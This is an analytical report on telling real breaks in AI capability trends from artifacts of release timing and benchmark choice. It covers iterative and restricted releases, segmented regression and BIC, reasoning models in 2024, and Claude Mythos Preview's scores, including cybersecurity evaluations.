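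### When the change in access is real

Knowing that the trend was steady would not have comforted a teacher whose pupils all discovered ChatGPT in the same month. In October they wrote their own essays, and by Christmas ChatGPT could write them. Calling this an artifact seems to deny a change that plainly happened.

People often confuse a step in *development* with a step in *access*. A step in development means that the best AI improved faster than the earlier trend. A step in access means that people could suddenly use an ability, however long it took to develop. ChatGPT was a very large step in access and a small one in development.

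A jump is a reason to change a forecast of the underlying trend, or to look for a discovery that explains it, only if it happened in development itself. Someone who saw ChatGPT was wrong to infer that AI research had just sped up, even if they were right to be impressed.

For anyone who has to cope with the effects, sudden changes in access matter more than how smoothly the capability improved in the laboratory. A company that needs three months to repair faults in its software still needs three months when attackers get a new tool, whether that tool took two weeks or two years to develop. Changes in access are also harder to forecast from benchmarks, because they depend on prices, usage limits, safety filters and app design.

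The distinction is imperfect, because ease of use can itself be an ability of the model. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT was better at inferring what people wanted, and Liam Fedus, another of its developers, said that the conversational training had made a big difference. This improvement barely showed up on standard benchmarks. So some of the apparent jump with ChatGPT was a real advance, though it built on models that developers had been using for months.

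Many people also get access to a capability before they start using it. OpenAI gave its free users a reasoning model all at once, but only a small minority used it on any given day. Three months later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". The effects of a sudden change in access may therefore spread over months or years, and the first people to use the new capability, including attackers, may not be typical users.

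### Releasing more often

OpenAI has long argued for making steps in access smaller. Its name for this policy is *iterative deployment*: releasing a series of gradually better models instead of working in secret and releasing one very capable model at the end. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, already preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.)

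OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment. The only way to prepare for that was to practise by treating weaker systems as if they were dangerous. The company now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use and misuse the current one. Frequent releases also give society time to adapt.

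More frequent releases make progress look more gradual only if the underlying trend is fairly smooth. Monthly releases can divide a year of steady progress into twelve small steps, but an ability that appears all at once during training will still look like a jump.

On his podcast in March 2024, Lex Fridman asked Altman whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT. "To me, it all feels pretty continuous", Altman replied. Fridman said that it felt like leaps from the outside. Altman said the goal was "not to have shock updates to the world", and he took Fridman's reaction as a sign that OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and should perhaps release models even more iteratively.

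Later in the interview, Altman gave a good explanation for the two impressions, although he did not connect it to them. He credited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever with the idea that the company multiplies about 200 medium-sized improvements into one giant one. If each improvement added 1%, the result would be about seven times as good as before. Staff would see the changes one by one, while customers would get all of them on release day.

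If progress is steady, releasing a model every month instead of every year makes each step a twelfth as large. It also keeps the public closer to the frontier, because the newest public model is on average two weeks old instead of six months. But someone who tries AI once a year still sees a full year of progress at once.

GPT-5's release fits this. It seemed a modest step only to people who had tried the models in between, which is roughly what Altman had wanted. It is hard to say how much the policy contributed to the smaller steps, because competition was also pushing companies to release models almost as soon as they were ready.

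Smaller steps have a drawback that Altman did not mention. Obsolete argues that iterative deployment may be "intrinsically flawed" because the press and public dismiss each small improvement and so fail to notice the total improvement. Companies can make the same mistake in safety testing. Before releasing a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI concluded that the model might only marginally increase biological capabilities compared with similar models. A tester who compares each model only with the previous one would call each of ten successive 7% increases marginal, even though together they nearly double the original level.

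### Restricted releases

In 2026, OpenAI began limiting some of its models to selected users. In April, it announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for computer security work, would go only to approved users (Business Today, *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access*, 2026). On 26 June, at the Trump administration's request, it gave GPT-5.6 to just 20 partners, but said such vetting should not become the long-term default (Quartz, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that a leading company had held its best model back from general release. Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April.

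"How we think about safety and alignment" says that OpenAI might limit risky models to trusted users, and Brundage considers staged release part of iterative deployment. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model, a decision it now attributes to its older view of progress as discontinuous. Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, disputes this. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment because it released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each stage.

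When a company first releases a model only to partners, they get each improvement early, while everyone else waits and may get several at once. The usual trend adds only about half an ECI point in two weeks, so a wait that short matters little, but a wait of several months can produce a large jump. If the company publishes test results when the partners get the model, the general release will surprise outsiders less, though the jump in what they can use will be just as large.

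OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It announced GPT-6 for everyone in ChatGPT on 7 October, just 34 days later. But it held back GPT-6.1 Astra amid a wider industry push to slow the development of increasingly autonomous systems, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

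Commercial incentives may also work against frequent releases. Mowshowitz notes that a company with an exceptional model for programming and research might not want to hand it to its competitors. Obsolete predicts that the temptation to withhold a model will be strongest once AI can automate AI research, because the company could quietly use the model to build the next one.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that a company must have a newly trained model on public release for at least 90 days before using it to help develop a more capable one. Amodei had suggested a waiting period before such use, initially 60 to 90 days. Under Patel's rule, a company could no longer use one secret model to build another and show the public only the last. OpenAI, for example, could not have used GPT-6.1 Astra to help build its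 replacement. The steps could still be large if each generation improved enough on the one before, and a company would face a hard choice over any model it considered unsafe to release.

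## How to tell a real trend break from a sampling artifact

A large jump at the public frontier may reflect a real change in progress, or it may come from a long wait between releases, a shrinking release delay, a steep test or a lucky score. The release itself rarely shows which, because an outlier, a level shift and a slope change can all begin with the same surprising score and differ in the scores that follow.

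Suppose that a company releases a model every quarter and gains 3 points each time. Its last model scored 100, so the next should score 103, but it scores 108. Without noise, the three releases after that would look like this:

| Kind of break | Next three scores | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 106, 109, 112 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Level shift | 111, 114, 117 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Slope change | 116, 124, 132 | 10, 15, 20 |

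After an outlier, the company returns to its old trend line. The model that scores 106 sets no record, so a best-so-far line stays at 108 for half a year, and the outlier looks like a breakthrough followed by a stall. After a level shift, the company keeps gaining 3 points a quarter from the higher level. After a slope change, it gains 8 points a quarter and moves further and further above the old line. A real break can also combine the two, with a jump followed by faster gains.

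The lack of a large jump is also poor evidence that the rate has stayed the same, because a change in slope has little effect at first. If the score is 100 when the rate rises from 3 points a quarter to 4.5, a model released one quarter later scores 104.5, only 1.5 points above the old trend. That gap is too small to look like a jump, but it grows to 6 points after a year.

### Six checks

The easiest check is to divide the size of the step by the time since the previous release and compare that rate with the earlier trend. Many apparent jumps turn out to fit the trend. But the rate is an average, so it cannot rule out a burst of progress between the two releases, and it is misleading if the delay between developing a model and releasing it has changed.

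If the rate still looks high, the next step is to compare the new score with the scatter around the old trend line. A *prediction interval* is the range in which the next release should fall if the old trend continues. It accounts for uncertainty about the line itself and for the scatter of individual models around it, and it widens as the line extends into the future. Ordinary scatter is an unlikely explanation for a score above the interval, but not an impossible one. If eight models set records in a year, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one lands above its 90% interval by luck. A score inside the interval is only weak evidence against a trend break, because the first model on a new trend may still be close to the old line.

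Later releases are the best guide to what kind of break has occurred. One surprising model, such as Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, cannot show whether the old rate will resume, but two or three successors usually can if the break is large compared with the noise. Waiting for them takes several months, and a forecaster may have to act before then. Plotting strong models that set no record is also important, because a chart of records leaves out the lower scores that would expose an outlier.

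A break that appears on only one test may come from the test itself. If a second measure with different tasks and graders shows a break at about the same time, a scoring error becomes unlikely. If rival companies' models also rise above the old trend line within a few months, the cause is probably a method that spread between companies rather than one company's lucky training run. Neither comparison helps much if the measures share tasks or if every company is training for the same kind of test.

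A change in inputs, such as computing power or training methods, is a plausible cause of the break and gives some indication of how long it will last. A single large increase in computing power might produce a level shift, while faster growth could change the slope. But AI companies change their methods all the time, so an analyst can find a candidate cause near almost any date. A larger input also doesn't guarantee a larger gain in capability, as the disappointing GPT-4.5 showed.

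None of these checks can show what happened between two releases. That requires dated scores from the gap itself, for instance from tests of a company's internal models or of versions saved during training. Such scores can distinguish a steady climb from a sudden one, but the company usually decides which scores to publish, and it may have tested its internal models under different conditions from its released ones.

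### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes an older way to size a jump. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for abrupt progress to help judge how likely it is in AI. Its measure is

size of jump in years = (new record − last record) / old rate − years since last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, the old rate was 2 units a year, and a new device reaches 800 five years later. The gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of more than 10 years as substantial and one of more than 100 as large. It calls a jump robust only if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. It also waits for a third point before treating a faster rate as the new trend.

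The formula subtracts the time since the last record, so a long gap alone cannot produce a jump. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the formula gives a jump of zero. This correction is sensible when releases are infrequent, but it also prevents the formula from detecting a real burst whose size matches the wait.

The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and is one of AI Impacts' largest cases. *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the largest ships of the Royal Navy, because no long record existed for ships in general. If ship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend by tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity.

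However, a hyperbola fits the navy's ships better. It steepens until it reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case around 1869. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early, and no ship built at that time could have been further ahead, however large, because the curve reaches infinite size 11 years later. So the ship was either four centuries or about a decade ahead, depending on the assumed trend.

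Later ships fit neither curve, and no one built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years, so it was an outlier in the terms used here. The ship lost money, and AI Impacts suggests that poor business sense may partly explain its size.

The measure is just as sensitive when applied to AI. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out 84 days after the previous record holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored 6.6 ECI points higher. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record had risen by 3 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini was two years early. But nearly all of that rise came after Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. At the rate from then until June, about 11 points a year, o1-mini was only four months early.

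Jumps and changes of slope often coincide. Of the trends that AI Impacts studied, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, in 1986 researchers found a new family of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The first member worked at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, which was surprising in theory but not far above the existing trend. The next year another worked at over 90 degrees, and by 1988 the record was about 125. AI Impacts describes the link between jumps and faster progress as a quick observation that needs checking, and it had deliberately looked for technologies with jumps. Still, the link is a reason not to dismiss a surprising release as a one-off.

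### Fitting a break

The standard statistical tool is *segmented regression*, which fits one line before a suspected break and another after it. In slightly simplified symbols, the equation in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* is

score = a + b × t + c × D + d × (t − T) × D + noise

where t is the date of a release and T is the date of the break. D is 0 before the break and 1 afterwards, so the last two terms do nothing until T. The old line starts at a and rises at the rate b. The level shift is c, and d is the change in slope. An outlier has no term of its own, and appears as unusually large noise in one score.

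*The performance of interrupted time series designs* explains that each side of the break needs at least two measurements, because a single point has no slope. Two on each side are still too few to test whether the break was due to chance. The equation has four unknowns, so it can fit any four scores exactly, leaving no scatter to compare the break against.

More generally, an equation with extra terms always fits past data at least as well as the same equation without them. Analysts therefore add a penalty. One common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

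BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of scores, k is the number of fitted quantities, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line. A lower BIC is better. With 17 scores, each extra fitted quantity adds 2.8 to the BIC. A bend adds two, a second slope and a date, so it has to cut the RSS by more than about 28% to lower the BIC.

Choosing the date of a break after seeing the data also makes false alarms more likely. A test of one date chosen in advance might have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing ten unrelated dates the same way would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real increase is smaller, but the best of many dates will still look more convincing than it should. Hansen (2012) notes in the lecture slides *Structural Breaks* that such a search needs much higher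 thresholds than usual.

Elliott and Müller, two econometricians, studied how to test a claim about the current value of a quantity, such as a growth rate, after a possible break at an unknown date. In one of their examples, the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors would have to rise to about 4.9 to keep false alarms at 5%, and a cut-off that high would miss many real breaks. They also note that a standard test would detect some economically important breaks less than a quarter of the time.

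Ho and colleagues tested their search for breaks on simulated data. When they doubled the speed of every model's progress, the search usually detected the change within two or three months. When they simulated perfectly steady progress, it still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. With a 38% false-positive rate, a detection would raise the probability of a real acceleration from 50% to only 72%, even if the search never missed one. Ho and colleagues recommend using the search to flag cases for further investigation.

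A break is also harder to detect with few scores. At the average spacing of the reasoning models that set ECI records, eight releases cover about a year. Even if the analyst knows that the break came exactly in the middle, the rate has to change by about 10 points a year, from 14 to 24, to stand out from those models' usual scatter by two standard errors. Twenty releases cover nearly three years, and a change of about 2.6 points a year is enough. Doubling the period halves the uncertainty in a slope, while doubling the number of releases within the same period cuts it by only about 30%.

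Climate scientists have far more data and still struggle to tell whether a trend has changed. A study reported by UC Santa Cruz (2024) found no recent surge in global warming. However, an increase in the warming rate in 2012 would have had to be at least 55% to be detectable by 2024, and a 35% increase in 2010 would become detectable only around 2035. The study therefore could not rule out a smaller acceleration. The references in RealClimate (2026) include a newer paper by Foster and Rahmstorf, "Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly".

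### The arrival of reasoning models in 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 on 17 December. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, compared with 14 for the best reasoning models.

The time between releases explains little of the rise. At 6 points a year, the 84 days before o1-mini would have added about 1.5 points, but the actual gain was 6.6. The next 96 days, up to o1, added another 6.0. Both gains correspond to more than 20 points a year.

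Whether o1-mini falls inside the prediction interval depends on which models the line is fitted to. The non-reasoning line is fitted to ten models, five of which came out after o1-mini. On the day o1-mini came out, the interval around that line ran from about 127 to 138, so its score of 136.6 was inside. A line fitted to only the five earlier models reaches 129.2 by that date. Its rough 90% interval, which ignores measurement error in the scores, runs from 125.6 to 132.8, so o1-mini is almost 4 points above the top. The choice of line doesn't matter for o1, which scored 142.7 in December, well above even the higher interval's limit of about 139.

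The table follows some later record holders and compares each with the non-reasoning line, extended at its old rate.

| Model | Released | ECI | Old line | Points above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 136.1 | 8.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 11.6 |
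| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 18.8 |

o1 was not an outlier, because later scores did not fall back towards the old trend line. Until March 2025 the scores fitted a level shift of about 8 points quite well, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly further above the old line than o1. From o3 onwards the distance kept growing, which suggests a change of slope. Someone following these scores would have needed at least seven months after o1-mini to tell a level shift from a change of slope, and longer to be confident.

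Other companies followed quickly. DeepSeek's R1 scored at the very top of the old line's interval in January 2025. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 141.8 in February, above the interval, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record in March. With several companies getting such results, one company's luck is an unlikely explanation. The inputs had also clearly changed, because companies were using heavier reinforcement learning and longer reasoning in those months.

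### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested whether the acceleration was an artifact of the index or of the release schedule. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits.

Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. One version contained every model that set a record on release. Another contained the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two had a value for every day. One kept each record's value until the next record, and the other drew a sloping line between records.

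Drawing sloping lines between the records removes most of the effect of more frequent releases. If a company on a steady trend goes from yearly to monthly releases, a curve through daily values that stay flat between records bends upwards as the public frontier catches up with the trend. With sloping lines, the daily values lie on the trend throughout, so the curve does not bend.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to every version of the data. One was a single straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, so that both the level and the slope could differ. A third could bend once, at a date chosen automatically, if the BIC justified it. The other five steepened smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola.

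Epoch AI then judged the curves by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the earliest four or five points, predicted the later ones, then added one more point to the fit and repeated the process. The main criterion was the error over the following six months. This test penalizes complexity, because a flexible curve that only traces the noise in past scores predicts later ones badly. To see how much the ranking depended on a few models, Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with individual releases, or a tenth of the days, left out.

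The pair of lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, while a single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. The conclusions held for all four versions of the data, so more frequent releases are unlikely to have created the whole acceleration. The study does not establish the cause, because Epoch AI knew which models were reasoning models when it drew the two lines. Epoch AI also describes its check on the ranking as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

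### April or September?

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should begin in September 2024 on the public record. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible dates for a single bend in 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit was 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Ho and colleagues also found a bend in April, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the factor of two they had set as the threshold for an alarm. But when Epoch AI applied its method to METR's time horizon, it found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

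The evidence for a bend in the ECI was moderate. The BIC fell from 50.4 for one line to 47.0 for two, so the data favour the bend by about 5.7 to 1. Someone who initially thought a single line three times as likely as a bend would now favour the bend by about two to one. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the scores, the 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

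That range ends just before the first reasoning models came out, but they could still be the cause, because the April date may come partly from Epoch AI's method. The method required the two lines to meet at the break. If the record jumped in September, a fit that allows no jumps has to start climbing earlier to reach the later scores.

Progress among non-reasoning models sped up too, which is direct evidence of an earlier start. A line through the nine that set records from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later rises by nearly 11 points a year. METR originally estimated a time horizon of about 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 30 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the horizon doubled more than twice in eight months without a reasoning model. That version of Sonnet also had a longer estimated horizon than the reasoning model o1-preview, which had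 one of 22 minutes, though the error ranges overlap heavily.

The slope is only 6 points a year because the non-reasoning record barely moved between GPT-4, which scored 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored only 121.9. Using that score instead would raise the slope to about 8 points a year.

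GPT-4 may have been an outlier. If it was ahead of the trend, a flat year on the best-so-far line would be expected afterward, and the rapid gains of 2024 would partly be other models catching up. In the older data that Epoch AI used to look for the bend, the record rose by about 22 points in the 15 months up to GPT-4, by less than one point in the following year, and at a rate of about 15 points per year after April 2024. These figures fit a pause in 2023 as well as they fit a break in 2024. The earliest scores are very uncertain, and Epoch AI warns against relying on them.

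Most likely, progress sped up in the first half of 2024 and reasoning models then sped it up further. The faster rate since September 2024 is much better established than its start date or the slower rate before it.

### How general was the acceleration?

The three measures that accelerated are only partly independent. They cover many of the same models, and the tests in Epoch AI's mathematics index also contribute to the ECI. If companies trained heavily for those tests, both indexes would accelerate. METR's time horizon is better corroboration because it uses METR's own tasks.

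All three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. WeirdML involves programming too, but recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits. Its result fits a real acceleration that was narrower than the ECI suggests, though the test's record could also be too short to show a break.

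In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR researcher joelbkr makes a similar case about the time horizon. He argues that the tasks most informative about the best models increasingly resemble those on which companies train them. Some of METR's hardest tasks may also favour AI because they include a scoring program that the model can run repeatedly as it works. He adds that about 20 effective data points are too few to tell a break reliably from noise, though luck becomes a less plausible explanation as more data comes in. He accepts that reinforcement learning sped up progress on the kind of task METR measures, but questions whether a more representative set of tasks would show the same change.

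A real trend break may not last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning added to it. On this view, reasoning produced rapid gains because it was new, and those gains might soon level off. The exponential trend would then end unless another breakthrough sustained it.

The levelling-off had not appeared by June 2026, four months after the paper, when Claude Fable 5 scored within a point of the 14-points-a-year line. METR's more recent figures also show faster progress. But the two accounts predict nearly the same scores until reasoning gains run out. If those gains do run out and progress returns to its old rate, the slope change of 2024 will have been a level shift that took years to complete.

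## Claude Mythos Preview: one release far above the line

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies and open-source projects, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. In the system card, the safety report for a new model, Anthropic wrote that the model's gains were above its previous trend. Classifying the 2024 break took at least seven months of later scores, and in April 2026 there was only one score.

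### How Anthropic measured the bend

The same system card introduced the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The company built it by adding hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, to Epoch AI's public data and refitting the index. Few models have taken both the internal and the public tests, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public ECI score.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots each of its models at its best setting, drops any model that did not beat the previous best, and fits one straight line up to a chosen earlier model and another after it. The *slope ratio* is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3. The slopes below come from the legend of Anthropic's chart, as transcribed by hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

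| Break placed at | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only the 61 days between that model's release and the Mythos announcement. Its slope of 67.4 points a year amounts to a rise of 11.3 points over those 61 days. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score 61 days later, the rise would have taken 122 days, the slope would have been 33.7 points a year, and the ratio would have been about 2.1. Such a delay is plausible, because Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class on general sale, came out 63 days after the Mythos announcement.

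The date could also be set earlier. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February, according to hugobowne's page *Claude Mythos Preview*. That was 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, so the 11.3-point rise would be a rate of more than 200 points a year. But this calculation would compare one model's internal date with another's public date and credit the February version with the April version's score.

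Placing the break earlier gives steadier ratios, both around 2, because the later line then covers more models and at least four months. But all three later lines end at Mythos Preview, so all three ratios depend on the same surprising score.

Anthropic recalculated the ratio without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index as of each past release date, to check whether every model looks like a break from the trend when it is new. It reported an upward bend whose size "varies significantly" with such changes. It worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure the model's ability precisely. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

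### Five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend

On 16 April, nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company conceded the new model was weaker than Mythos Preview. The system card for Opus 4.7 used a simpler comparison than the slope ratio. Anthropic fitted one line, rising by 13.6 points a year, through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and measured how far Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were above it.

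Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, which rises 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead.

The 5.8-point gap is probably more than noise, though the chance that it is only noise is not negligible. Anthropic published a 95% interval of about four points either way for a later model of the same class. If the interval for Mythos Preview was similar, and if Anthropic's models scatter around their line about as much as record holders do on the public ECI, the gap is roughly two and a half times the combined uncertainty.

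The position of Opus 4.7 suggests that Mythos Preview's extra points came from a larger model rather than a faster trend. Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier above Opus and costs about five times as much. Benjamin Todd takes this as a sign that it is about five times as large in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* When a company starts selling a larger size of model, its best score rises once, and each size can then keep improving at the old rate. If Anthropic's research had sped up overall, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, because it was developed in the same months. Zvi Mowshowitz also attributes the excess to Mythos Preview's size in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

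This comparison is inconclusive. Nine days is far too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7, so the comparison can't show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research. A better training method might also work first, or work best, in a large model. Anthropic may also have used Mythos Preview's output to train Opus 4.7, in which case the smaller model may have needed that help to stay on the line.

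Claude Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. Anthropic scored it on a smaller set of 11 evaluations, which gave 154.1 for Opus 4.7, 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 came 42 days after Opus 4.7 and scored 1.4 points higher, a rate of about 12 points a year, slightly below the old trend.

The next two releases, both Opus models, did not set a record. Anthropic calculates the slope ratio only from models that do, so the figures of 1.86 and 4.28 did not change.

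### Compared with other companies' models

The AECI line contains only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic was behind on the public index. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex to the same day as Opus 4.6 and scores it more than a point higher. When a company is catching up, a release that looks like a large jump compared with its own earlier models can look ordinary on a chart that includes every company's models.

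Several people therefore estimated what Mythos Preview would score on the public ECI. The most careful attempt is by pointestimate, in *How good is Mythos?*, and gives three answers:

- Epoch AI's own code, run on the benchmarks that Anthropic had reported, gave 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend across all companies.
- A version with a different selection of benchmarks gave 161.5, or two months ahead.
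- A direct conversion, based on models that have both an AECI and an ECI score, gave 161, or 1.6 months ahead.

The uncertainty ranges run from about one month behind the trend to four and a half months ahead of it.

A score of 161 would be 6 points above Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models rises about 2.3 points over the 61 days between the two models. Another 2.2 points make up for Opus 4.6 having been below the line. The remaining gap of about 1.4 points is close to the usual scatter of single models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement.

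The conversion is disputed. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI scale, but Anthropic released two models under that name. abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic mistakenly gave the 130 to the later model in the Mythos Preview system card, then corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. Todd had heard that the mistake made Anthropic's numbers too high, so that an estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview was probably slightly too high as well. Correcting it would bring the model even closer to the public trend, but would not remove the bend on Anthropic's own chart, because stretching a scale leaves the ratio of the two slopes unchanged.

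Todd also treated the converted score and the AECI as two measures that disagreed. A reader correctly pointed out that the best-known conversion, by Ramez Naam, uses Anthropic's own AECI data. The two results differ mainly because they compare the same model with different rivals. pointestimate's calculation from public benchmarks is more independent, but it still depends on which tests Anthropic chose to report.

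One of those tests, the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, shows how a single benchmark can exaggerate a step. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on it, ten months ahead of the trend. Earlier scores had been flat for nearly a year, and OpenAI had found faults in at least 16% of the problems, some of which reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84% at most. pointestimate suspects the extra points come partly from memorised answers, though Anthropic denies that memorisation is a main cause of the improvement.

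pointestimate also objects to the date. Other models enter the chart on the day of general release, while Mythos Preview enters on the day of its system card, when most customers could not use it. A lead of one or two months could come entirely from that difference.

### At the limit of METR's tasks

Mythos Preview was too capable for METR's time horizon test to provide a reliable second measurement. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR now labels every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

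The interval is compatible with almost any view of the release. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. A rise to 16 hours in 61 days is one doubling every five months, which would be no acceleration. A rise to 55 hours would be more than two doublings in two months. The lower end of the interval would make the new model worse than the old one.

The choice of index made a large difference to two forecasts made beforehand. abstatisticalconsulting found that the AECI predicted the horizons of earlier models almost perfectly, and used it to forecast 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. Donahue (2026) forecast 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, using a different combined score fitted to 14 reasoning models.

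The horizon at an 80% success rate is shorter, so METR's tasks can still measure it. The AECI implied a horizon of 5.5 hours. The only published figure seems to be 3 hours and 6 minutes, from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, which is not a strong source. If the number is right, Mythos Preview fell well short of the AECI's prediction but was still a large advance on Opus 4.6, which Todd puts at about one hour. METR tested an early version, which may have been weaker than the one Anthropic scored.

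### A bigger jump in hacking

The strongest evidence for a real break comes from cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend measured since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

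A month earlier, pointestimate had pooled the public results and found Mythos Preview less than one month ahead, and slightly behind GPT-5.5. Some of those results came from a February version of the model, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while Epoch AI's figure is for the much stronger version that partners received in April. Several of the older tests were also nearly saturated, so they could not show how far ahead the model was. pointestimate had considered one of these, CyberGym, the best evidence against a large jump, but Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated because some of its task descriptions are too vague for any model to reach 100%.

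Anthropic's results for three of its models, with their safety filters switched off, show how much depends on the test.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: average steps towards a full attack, out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Firefox: partial control or better | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox: complete working attack | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

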